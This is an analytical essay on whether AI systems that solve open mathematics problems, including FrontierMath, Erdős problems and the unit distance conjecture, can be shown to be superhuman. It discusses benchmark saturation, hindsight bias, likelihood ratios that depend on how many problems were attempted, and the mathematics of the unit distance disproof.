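# Can solving open research problems show that an AI is superhuman at mathematics?

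## What "superhuman at mathematics" can mean, and how it has been tested

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question for which, at a given date, nobody knows a proof or a refutation. It may have been open for a few months or for several generations. In 2026 AI systems began to solve open problems in large numbers. *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, by the French mathematician Gabriel Peyré (2026), describes the autumn's results. In September a model from the American company OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A month later OpenAI posted more than 700 manuscripts on hundreds of problems. In November its rival Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

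These systems may now be superhuman at mathematics, but "superhuman" has several meanings, and a solved problem is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

### Proofs, counterexamples and Lean

There are two ways to settle a general claim. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the claim holds in every case it covers, and usually there are infinitely many cases. A counterexample is a single object for which the claim fails, and one is enough. In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published this line:

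27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm it in a minute. Finding it took almost two hundred years and a computer.

AI systems have produced results of both kinds. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave several models 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the claim in problem 126 and refuted the one in problem 74 with a counterexample.

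Checking a long proof by hand is slow, so Epoch AI accepted only solutions written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm every step. A pass in Lean means that the proof establishes the statement as someone typed it in. If that person mistranslated the original question, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean surely has bugs too, though Epoch AI expects them to cause very few false passes. Proofs can also become much longer when translated into Lean. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A pass also doesn't show whether the result was hard to find or worth finding.

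### Better than whom, and at what?

The weakest sense of "superhuman" is "better than a typical expert", but whether an AI meets even this standard can depend on how the human results are counted. In 2025 Epoch AI brought about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to MIT, divided them into eight teams, and gave each team four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 questions. The questions came from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.) Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19%, while o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark, solved 22%. If a question counts as solved when any team solved it, the human score rises to 35%.

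So the same performance was above human level when compared with the average team and below it when compared with all eight teams pooled. Neither comparison is quite fair. Pooling gives the humans eight attempts to the model's one, while the average understates human ability because no team had a specialist in all four advanced subjects. The model beat the average team by less than one question out of 23.

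A stricter reading compares the AI with the best expert in each field. The closest thing to a test comes from First Proof (2026), a project that gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have already solved, with solutions of at most twelve pages. In October 2026 it gave five systems ten such problems, in fields from topology to statistics, with 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised answers. ProofCouncil, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

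No living mathematician is a leading specialist in all those fields, so these systems have probably passed any individual in breadth. Depth is harder to judge, because a human had already solved every problem on the list and the best specialists in each field did not attempt the problems under the same time limit.

"Superhuman" can also mean better than the whole profession working over decades. Only open problems can test this, because they are the only ones the profession has tried and failed to solve. How much that failure means depends on how hard people tried, which the label "open" doesn't show. Many Erdős problems received little attention and were solved with modest effort once someone tried, while others became central to whole subfields. When Epoch AI launched a *FrontierMath* pilot set of unsolved problems, it questioned whether the first open problems solved by AI were significant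 and how hard anyone had previously tried to solve them.

Outperforming mathematicians on one problem is a smaller feat than outperforming them on problems in general, and to tell the two apart we need to know how many problems the system attempted. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the results up to July 2026 an "existence proof". They establish that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, but not how often it does.

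The most demanding reading covers every part of research, including choosing questions and building theories. Several mathematicians now emphasise this reading. Peyré accepts that AI finds proofs Peyré would have missed, and thinks it makes little sense to ask whether human or machine "does maths better". For Peyré, the profession's appeal lies in noticing in conversation that one idea might shed light on two distant problems, and in slowly building a concept that others can use. Two Chinese mathematicians make similar points in 央视网's *AI成为“数学高手”，数学界为何喜忧参半？* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster. Tian Ye of the Chinese Academy of Sciences grants that new ideas have emerged from AI's work but says this is far from all of mathematics. Dong Bin of Peking University wants colleagues to spend less time on existing open problems and more on posing new ones and creating new theories.

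I think the distinction is real, though nobody has a good way to measure it. A sceptic could object that it only moves the standard to whatever AI cannot do yet.

Tian points out that a grant application used to consist of a plan for solving a problem. AI might now solve that problem in two days, and funders have no simple way to decide whom to support instead.

A question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, gives one possible definition of "superhuman". The AI must be able to solve any problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medallists, winners of mathematics' best-known prize, could solve. It must also be cheaper and faster than the best humans. The question includes a separate test for an AI that solves a famous open problem but regularly fails on questions human mathematicians can answer. The test is whether we would consider a human with exactly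 those abilities the greatest mathematician of all time, so one spectacular solution may not be enough. The definition leaves out research taste, the knack of knowing what to ask, so an AI could meet it and still fall short of the fourth reading.

Even an AI that met all four readings need not be a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in 1965, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to build still better ones. Mathematics is also only one of them, and an AI can be much better at it than at others. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning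 Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described an informal trial in which top models scored around 40% at matching the parts of an IKEA kit to the steps of its manual, a task that seems to take people well under half an hour.

### How FrontierMath filled up

For years the usual way to test mathematical ability was to set problems with known answers. Each test eventually reached saturation, meaning that systems scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* traces the sequence. A collection of school questions that Google DeepMind released in 2019 lasted until 2023. MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, appeared in 2021, when the best models scored about 5% and an average computer science PhD student about 40%. By 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%. In 2025 experimental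 systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

FrontierMath was supposed to stay difficult for longer. Epoch AI built it with more than sixty mathematicians, using original, unpublished problems. Tier 1 is roughly hard undergraduate and olympiad material, Tier 2 is for graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early research career. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each turned a few weeks of research into one question. Models don't have to prove their answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

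When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, leading models scored under 2%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might need several years to solve the hardest problems, and Epoch AI later wrote that some in Tier 4 might remain unsolved by AI for decades. By the end of 2025 the best score on the main set was 40.7%, very close to the median forecast of 40% in a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls predicting, after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

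Forecasts about unsolved problems were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, partly because Todd did not expect FrontierMath to saturate so fast and thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having novel insights.

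Scores on Tier 4 also rose. The best was about 5% in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for Astra. That month Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

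OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions. If that access had inflated its scores, its models should do worse on the problems Epoch AI withholds. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3 and 52% on the others. In Tier 4, it scored 55% on the withheld problems and 25% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The test itself was also faulty. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run and 46% when it had 32 tries at each problem, with each doubling of the tries adding less. All models together had solved 57% at least once. Errors in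 the answer key probably explain some of this apparent limit on the models' ability.

By the autumn, Astra's unrounded score on Tier 4 was 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps unpublished. Even a much more capable successor could solve only one more of them.

Adding more problems of the same type would not remove a deeper limit. Somebody had to know each answer to write the question, so a perfect score can only show that a system matches the people who wrote the questions. It might match them faster, more cheaply and in every field at once, but the score cannot show that it goes beyond what mathematicians collectively know how to do. Epoch AI had anticipated this in May. Reasoning tests had traditionally used tasks that were text-only, short enough for an expert to finish in hours, easy to grade, and within the reach of human experts. Testers would now have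 to give up at least one of these requirements. Dropping the last one allows them to use problems that nobody has solved, with Lean or a verifier (a program that checks whether a proposed solution meets a problem's conditions) in place of the answer key. Scores on these problems have room to rise again. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed Tier 4, solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's standard run, on a budget of $300 per problem.

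People disagree about whether solving such problems would make a superhuman system recognisable. Some argue that solutions look easier once people have read them, so even a superintelligence known for the problems it solved might seem mundane. Others argue that impressions matter less than whether a measure keeps separating stronger systems from weaker ones above the human level. Open problems can do that only while enough of them are left, so the fraction still unsolved also matters.

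## The argument that solved problems will look ordinary, and the reply that a measure needs room at the top

In December 2024, a month after FrontierMath's launch, people in an online discussion considered whether unsolved problems would make a better test of AI, provided somebody first estimated how hard each one was. One commenter thought this condition contrived and argued that a model would prove its capability by solving any open problem, whatever its difficulty. The commenter reasoned that mathematicians often say no easy problems are left, that open problems lie at the edge of what anybody knows, and that people who aren't highly specialised rarely find one they can solve.

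Another commenter replied that a benchmark is useful only if it is neither too easy nor too hard. Most mathematics rests on a list of axioms called ZFC, and some statements are independent of ZFC, meaning the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. The best-known is the continuum hypothesis, about the sizes of infinite sets. The commenter argued that no computer program could resolve such a statement, and that many statements that do have proofs may stay out of reach of people and machines for a very long time. Every AI would score zero on a benchmark full of these statements.

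The critic objected that ZFC isn't special, since mathematicians can work from other axioms and a system with real mathematical ability should be able to as well. This is fair, and even within ordinary mathematics, proving a statement independent is a result in its own right. Paul Cohen won a Fields Medal largely for proving the continuum hypothesis independent. Even so, if an unknown share of the problems in a benchmark have no attainable answer, nobody can tell how close a system is to the best possible score.

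The critic wanted to know whether a system had reached a certain level, while the other commenter wanted to compare systems, which takes problems that some of them solve and others don't. The critic's favourite test was to have a model translate the whole undergraduate curriculum into a proof checker such as Lean, where, the critic complained, even easy facts about solving linear equations were still missing. A model that managed this would have done something impressive and useful, but the test couldn't distinguish it from a much better model that completed the same translation.

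### Why a superintelligence might look ordinary

The critic took it for granted that people would recognise a solved open problem as an achievement. There is an argument that they would not, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People think an open problem is hard mainly because others have tried and failed to solve it.
2. Once somebody publishes a solution, people judge the problem by the solution instead.
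3. People accept a solution when they can check it, and they check it by breaking it into steps small enough to follow.
4. Readers who have followed every step underestimate how hard it was to find them.
5. So a problem looks easier after an AI has solved it than it did before, however able the AI is.
6. If people know a superintelligence mainly by the problems it solves, it will therefore look ordinary to them.

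The claim about small steps (3) is weaker than it used to be. In July 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps that had been open for 87 years. The economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, reported that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Lean also lets people accept a proof without reading it, so they may never see whether its steps look obvious.

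A bigger gap lies between (5) and (6). Suppose that reading a solution makes every problem look two points easier on a ten-point scale. A nine then looks like a seven and a five looks like a three, so a system that solves nines still stands out from one that solves fives. The conclusion follows only if hindsight lowers the nines much more than the fives, so that both end up near three, and the premises give no reason to expect that.

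Järviniemi (2024), in *Near-mode thinking on AI*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on hindsight, arguing that being superhuman at something is often "much more mundane" than it sounds because it can consist of many small advantages. A superhuman chess player looks a little further ahead and makes slightly fewer errors. A superhuman juggling robot would juggle a couple more balls than a person can and throw them a bit higher. Järviniemi, who juggles, doubted that a video of it would look very impressive. A superhuman programmer would know more, work faster and make fewer simple bugs. Järviniemi concluded that the first AIs able to transform the world might behave in ways that look quite ordinary, but worried that later ones could be better in ways humans cannot comprehend.

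"Mundane" can mean several things here, with different implications for how able a system is. In the hindsight argument, it describes a method that looks ordinary once people have read it. That is weak evidence of ability either way, because a brilliant search and a routine one can both end in a list of ordinary steps.

Successes can also become so frequent that people stop noticing them. In the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described how people move from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel: "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes." By July 2026, Smith was describing solving Erdős problems as almost child's play for the best models. The hundredth solution gets less attention than the first, even though a hundred solutions are much better evidence of ability than one, provided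 that we know how many problems the system tried.

Or daily life may stay the same. Smith thought machines smarter than people had certainly arrived, yet people were still driving to work and collecting paychecks. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, wrote that superintelligence had come and "turned out to be kind of incremental". Explanations differ. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns, much as a ball can get only slightly rounder once it is close to a perfect sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many real tasks, such as forecasting elections, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near that limit.

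All of these explanations are compatible with AI being good at mathematics. Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, described a world in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still doing most white-collar jobs worse than people. Hilton counted an AI as vastly superhuman if it could formally prove or refute, within a couple of hours, any statement that a human mathematician could have informally proved or refuted in about ten years. Hilton expected such a system to upend mathematics and theoretical physics, but thought that most experimental sciences would speed up much less, because a shortage of theorems isn't what holds them back. A lack of change in daily life is therefore poor evidence about what an AI can prove.

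### Hindsight bias and the AI effect

Psychologists have tested something close to the claim that readers underestimate the difficulty of finding a solution (4). In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar historical event, such as the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account contained reasons to expect either side to win. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raiding tactics, and the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. Participants then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

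MediaCat's *I knew it all along* reports 547 participants in five groups. One group was told nothing about how the event had ended. Each of the other four was told that a different one of the four possible outcomes had happened, so most of them were misinformed. This let Fischhoff separate the effect of believing an outcome from the effect of its being true. People gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they thought had occurred, and their ratings of how relevant each fact in the account had been also shifted to suit that outcome. Similarly, a mathematician who has read a proof may see the one lemma that mattered as an obvious place to start, when beforehand it was one among hundreds.

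*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more recent experiment in which people judging in hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61%, compared with 50% for judgements in foresight. Some participants judged in hindsight first and then were asked to judge as if in foresight. Their average fell from 59% to 49%, even though they still knew what had happened. So people may be able to set an outcome aside when asked, which would make the bias easier to correct than the hindsight argument suggests.

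FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed, including one from 2025. Hindsight bias has several parts, which can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the reverse of the usual effect. But their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened. Someone could therefore be astonished by an AI's proof and later falsely remember having expected it.

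All these experiments are about how likely an event seems, whereas the argument is about how hard it seems to find a proof. The findings plausibly extend to proofs, but these studies don't test that.

Fischhoff worried that hindsight bias keeps people from learning. The abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research (2025)* warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future", because people who don't notice that events surprised them have no reason to change how they forecast. Written forecasts help because memory can't alter them. AI researchers recorded their guesses in the December 2024 survey, so nobody can now say that the field expected AI to solve problems as famous as the Millennium Prize ones by 2026.

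Unlike hindsight bias, which is a mistake about the past, the "AI effect" is a change in what people mean by "intelligence". Once machines can do a task, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. According to Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, people a hundred years ago probably thought intelligence included quick calculation and a good memory. Computers then far surpassed people at both, and people began to use the word for what machines still couldn't do.

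Sometimes people are right to change the standard. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as number series, and could do nothing else. IQ tests work on people because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. This was not true of the program, so it was sensible to stop treating its score as a sign of general intelligence.

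Mathematicians can make the same kind of argument about open problems. Solving one used to imply that a person had deep knowledge of a field, good judgement about what to try and the ability to work for months without a result. An AI might solve one in a different way, with only some of those abilities. This objection is much more convincing when people make it before the result and say what would change their minds. In August 2026, Borretti's *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* made predictions for the opposing side, listing the ways people would explain away AI's results and how events would probably refute each one.

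### When a lower rating is justified

Reading a solution can teach us something about the problem, so lowering our estimate of its difficulty afterwards is not always a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated a legitimate revision with an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the next ball will be blue is 50%. It turns out to be blue. We should now put the chance of drawing blue from this urn above 50%, because the fifth ball is further evidence about its contents. If every proportion was equally plausible at the start, the correct figure is 4/7, or about 57%. But Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that in real life most such increases only make an event seem less surprising.

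In mathematics, the contents of the urn correspond to the problem's true difficulty, and some discoveries are real evidence about that difficulty. If the solution turns out to be a known theorem applied to a question that specialists in that theorem had never seen, the problem had stayed open through neglect, and we should lower our estimate of its difficulty. We should also lower it if several mathematicians, given the same week and the same tools, find the solution independently.

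Easy-to-follow steps are much weaker evidence that a problem was easy, because we would expect them in proofs of hard problems too. If a proof depends on ten choices, each with twenty reasonable-looking options, a reader follows only ten steps, while someone searching blindly faces 20¹⁰ possible paths, about ten trillion. The finished proof doesn't show the paths that failed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has proposed an informal measure that is closer to this kind of difficulty: the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof.

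An example with invented numbers shows how much a simple-looking solution should change a reader's mind. Suppose that before the solution appeared, there was a 50% chance that the problem was truly hard and a 50% chance that people had merely neglected it. Suppose also that 90% of neglected problems turn out to have solutions that look simple on the page, as do 70% of truly hard ones. If this solution looks simple, the chance that the problem was truly hard falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%. That drop justifies slightly more confidence that the problem was easy, but not certainty.

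Judging a problem's difficulty before it is solved is only a partial remedy, because people often don't know how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview early in 2026 that the time a problem takes a human is a poor guide, because a professional might need longer on an olympiad problem than the best students, who train for a narrow set of techniques. Perhaps the best way to judge difficulty, he said, is to look at the structure of the finished proof. But when the proof comes from a model, this leads people to say, "Well, that wasn't that hard. I just pressed a button," which moves the goalposts.

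Litt had tried to set a standard in advance, predicting that AI would soon settle "mildly interesting" conjectures. Litt meant conjectures that someone had stated in print and really cared about, and that somebody had ideally spent at least a few hours on. By the time of the interview some results arguably qualified, but it was unclear how interesting those problems were. It was easy to check afterwards whether a conjecture had been published, but how interesting it was remained open to the same argument as before.

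### One problem named in advance, or one out of a thousand

How impressive a solution looks is therefore an unreliable guide. Counting solutions avoids that difficulty, but only if we count the failures as well.

Suppose two hypothetical systems attempt a long list of open problems. One is superhuman and solves a randomly chosen problem with probability 0.20. The other is not superhuman, but it is persistent and has broad knowledge of the literature, and it solves one with probability 0.005. Litt's description of the models of early 2026 suggests how the second system might work. Given a statement in algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for it, or something close to it, and then added a step or two. Litt also expected AI to make it very easy to try the first dumb idea that comes to mind on a great many problems.

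We want to use a system's results to judge whether it is superhuman or merely patient. The likelihood ratio is the probability of those results if the system is superhuman, divided by their probability if it is merely patient. It measures how strongly the results favour one answer over the other, and a ratio of 1 means that they favour neither.

Suppose someone draws one problem at random, announces it, and the system solves it. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.005 = 40. If we had thought the two possibilities equally likely, we should now be about 98% sure that the system is superhuman. If we had given the superhuman possibility only a 1% chance, we should now give it about 29%. This supports the critic's point in the 2024 discussion that a single solved problem can be strong evidence, whatever the solution looks like afterwards.

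Now suppose that the system works through 1,000 problems and we hear only that it solved at least one. The superhuman system is practically certain to do so. The patient system fails at all of them with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.0067, so it succeeds at least once with probability 0.9933. The ratio is about 1.007, so the news is almost no evidence that the system is superhuman, even though the same solution might have given a ratio of 40 to 1 if someone had named the problem beforehand.

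| Problems tried | Chance of at least one success, superhuman | Chance of at least one success, patient | Likelihood ratio | Expected successes, superhuman and patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 0.2 and 0.005 |
| 10 | 89% | 4.9% | 18 | 2 and 0.05 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39% | 2.5 | 20 and 0.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.007 | 200 and 5 |

The last column restores the information that the fourth one loses. Out of 1,000 problems, the superhuman system should solve about 200, and will rarely solve fewer than 175 or more than 225. The patient system should solve about 5 and will hardly ever solve more than a dozen. If we know the full count, 56 or more successes favour the superhuman system and 55 or fewer favour the patient one. Each extra success multiplies the odds in favour of the superhuman system by about 50.

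A company that announced solutions to five old open problems would make headlines, but what they showed about its AI would depend on how many problems it had tried. Five solutions from 1,000 attempts would be overwhelming evidence that the AI was not the superhuman system in this example, which would have solved far more, while five from five would be overwhelming evidence that it was. Readers could see the same solutions and be equally impressed in both cases.

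Once many AI systems can each solve some open problem, solving one no longer distinguishes them, but the share of a stated list that each can solve still does. Such figures have been hard to get. A commenter on Understanding AI, a newsletter, guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried with Astra. The commenter had no good evidence for the rate, only a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown that the company had also tried other problems without success, including the Millennium Prize problems.

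The example simplifies real tests by using one list and giving each system one try per problem. A list of neglected questions would make the patient system look stronger than it is. With 45 independent tries at each problem, the patient system would solve about 20% of the list, the same share as the superhuman system in a single try. Real tries aren't independent, and repeated attempts at FrontierMath brought smaller and smaller gains. Still, the fractions two systems solve are comparable only if the systems had similar budgets.

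Counting problems that have been solved at least once is useful for a different purpose, which is forecasting. Epoch AI counted the FrontierMath problems that any model had ever solved, reasoning that if today's models can sometimes find the right idea for a problem, future models will probably be able to solve it reliably.

### Keeping room at the top

A fraction can saturate as well, and a list on which every system solves almost nothing is no more informative. A simple model of testing, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, makes this precise. It gives each system an ability *a* and each problem a difficulty *d* on the same scale, and sets the probability of a solution at

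1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the system solves the problem half the time. The effect of a one-unit gap in ability between two systems therefore depends on the problems they are given. On a list of 100 problems where the weaker system averages 50, the stronger one averages about 73. On an easy list of 100 where the weaker one averages 99, the stronger one averages 99.6. On a very hard list of 100, the averages are 0.1 and 0.27, so both will usually score zero. The gap in ability is the same each time, but only the first list is likely to reveal it. This is the mathematical form of the 2024 reply that a benchmark must be neither too easy nor too hard. It also means that a list can't stay useful forever, because the right difficulty depends on the systems being tested.

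Chess shows that measurement can continue far above the human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have improved enormously since. A grandmaster watching two of today's best programs might not be able to tell which is stronger, and each move might look only slightly better than a human one, as Järviniemi suggested. But the programs can play each other, and their Elo ratings depend only on the results, however ordinary the play looks. A program rated 400 points above its opponent should take about ten of every eleven points, and this holds even when no human could win a game against either.

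Mathematics has no direct equivalent of head-to-head play between two systems. Open problems have to take the place of the opponent, but each problem's difficulty is fixed, so people must keep supplying harder ones. Another option is to ask a system for the best construction it can find and score it with no maximum, so that a better construction always gets a higher score.

There are plenty of harder problems. A commentary that Epoch AI published on its own set of open problems notes that whenever one is solved, "there is a more difficult variant lurking on the horizon". Hilton expected the difficulty of open problems to run from just beyond current mathematicians to impossible. That range is mostly an advantage for a measure, because a list of problems spread across it can distinguish between weak systems as well as between strong ones. The impossible problems don't affect the comparison,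 but they rule out a perfect score.

Good problems are scarcer. In September 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Tao's warning that people were mining the supply of fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it, and that mathematicians might respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Test-makers could keep writing harder variants, but a system's score on those would be weaker evidence of whether it can solve problems that mathematicians care about.

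## The unit distance problem: a famous conjecture whose disproof looked natural afterwards

If the hindsight argument is right, an open problem will look easier once an AI has solved it. Testing this on a real case requires records of how hard people thought the problem was beforehand, and those for the unit distance problem are unusually good. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He offered $300 in 1982, and $500 by 1995, to anyone who proved or refuted his conjecture about the answer. On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, included the unit distance problem in a list of the top ten. AI had been solving easier ones, and Bloom wanted to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial.

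Five weeks later, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had refuted the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the history of the problem, a simplified proof, and reactions that OpenAI solicited from nine mathematicians. Several describe how their opinions changed as they learned more.

### Erdős's grid

A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid with unit spacing has about 2*n*. Erdős saw that a finer grid does better. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives small examples. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4, because 3² + 4² = 5² means that some slanting steps also have length 1. With a spacing of 1/√65, it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² +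 7². But a finer grid with the same number of points covers less of the plane, so more of these neighbours would lie outside it. On a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 unit distances, while 1/√65 gives only 912.

We can treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. When *a* and *b* are whole numbers, this is called a Gaussian integer. Some ordinary primes can be factored into Gaussian integers: 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). To find a point whose squared distance from the origin is 65, we multiply one factor of 5 by one factor of 13. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) gives 4 + 7*i*, and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) gives 8 − *i*. Each further prime of this type doubles the number of choices, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32 neighbours. But each new prime also increases the squared distance, which requires a larger grid, and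 the primes themselves keep growing.

With the best choice of spacing, Erdős's grid has about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) unit distances, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero very slowly as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In the form that carried the prize, the conjecture was that for any fixed exponent above 1, say 1.001, all large enough sets of *n* points have fewer than *n*^1.001 unit distances. Nobody could prove anything close to this. The best upper bound is still a constant times *n*^(4/3), which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984.

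### How the model beat the grid

*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) explains the main idea with a simpler puzzle. Adding two of the eight numbers 0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 14 gives 26 different results, and subtracting one from another gives 25. The same comparison can be made for lists of *d* numbers, each drawn from the same eight, by adding or subtracting the lists entry by entry. There are then 26^*d* sums and 25^*d* differences, so the number of sums is about the 1.012th power of the number of differences, however large *d* is.

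The plane has only two dimensions, so the model got its extra dimensions from number fields. A number field consists of the fractions, some solutions of polynomial equations, such as *i* or √3, and everything we can make from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one member. For example, the numbers *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fractions, form a number field of degree 4. The construction goes roughly as follows.

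1. **Build a grid in many dimensions.** Take the numbers *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3 with whole *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each is a point in the plane, but together they fill it so densely that they don't form a grid. Replacing √3 with −√3 gives each number a second value. If we plot both values at once, the numbers spread out into a proper grid in four dimensions. In the same way, the fields the model used, of degree 2*f*, give each number *f* values and form grids in 2*f* dimensions.
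2. **Project part of the grid onto the plane.** Keep only the numbers whose values all lie within a fixed bound, which leaves finitely many. Then ignore every value except the first, which is a point in the plane.
3. **Look for numbers of absolute value 1.** One example is (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero. In the fields the model chose, a number with absolute value 1 keeps it in all *f* values. Adding it to a point therefore moves the point by exactly one unit in the plane and by only one unit in each ignored value. Unless the point was near the bound, its new neighbour is in the set too. (The grid has to include fractions with some fixed denominator, so that numbers like (3 + 4*i*)/5 belong to it.)
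4. **Make many of them from the same few primes.** Among the Gaussian integers, 101 splits into one pair of factors, 10 + *i* and 10 − *i*. In a suitable field of degree 2*f* it splits into *f* pairs, and each pair offers a separate choice. The number of combinations grows exponentially with *f*, yet the prime is still 101.
5. **Keep the failures of factorisation under control.** In many number fields some of these factors aren't actual numbers in the field. They do fall into a finite number of classes, and dividing one combination by another from the same class gives a genuine number. So the construction works if the number of classes grows more slowly than the number of combinations. A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from the 1960s provides an endless sequence of fields, of higher and higher degree, in which it does.

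The set then has about *A*^*f* points, and a point has on average at least *B*^*f* neighbours at distance 1, where *A* and *B* are fixed and *B* is more than 1. For example, if *A* were 10¹⁰⁰ and *B* were 10, a set of *n* points would have about *n*^0.01 neighbours per point, and so about *n*^1.01 pairs at distance 1. Any fixed increase in the exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

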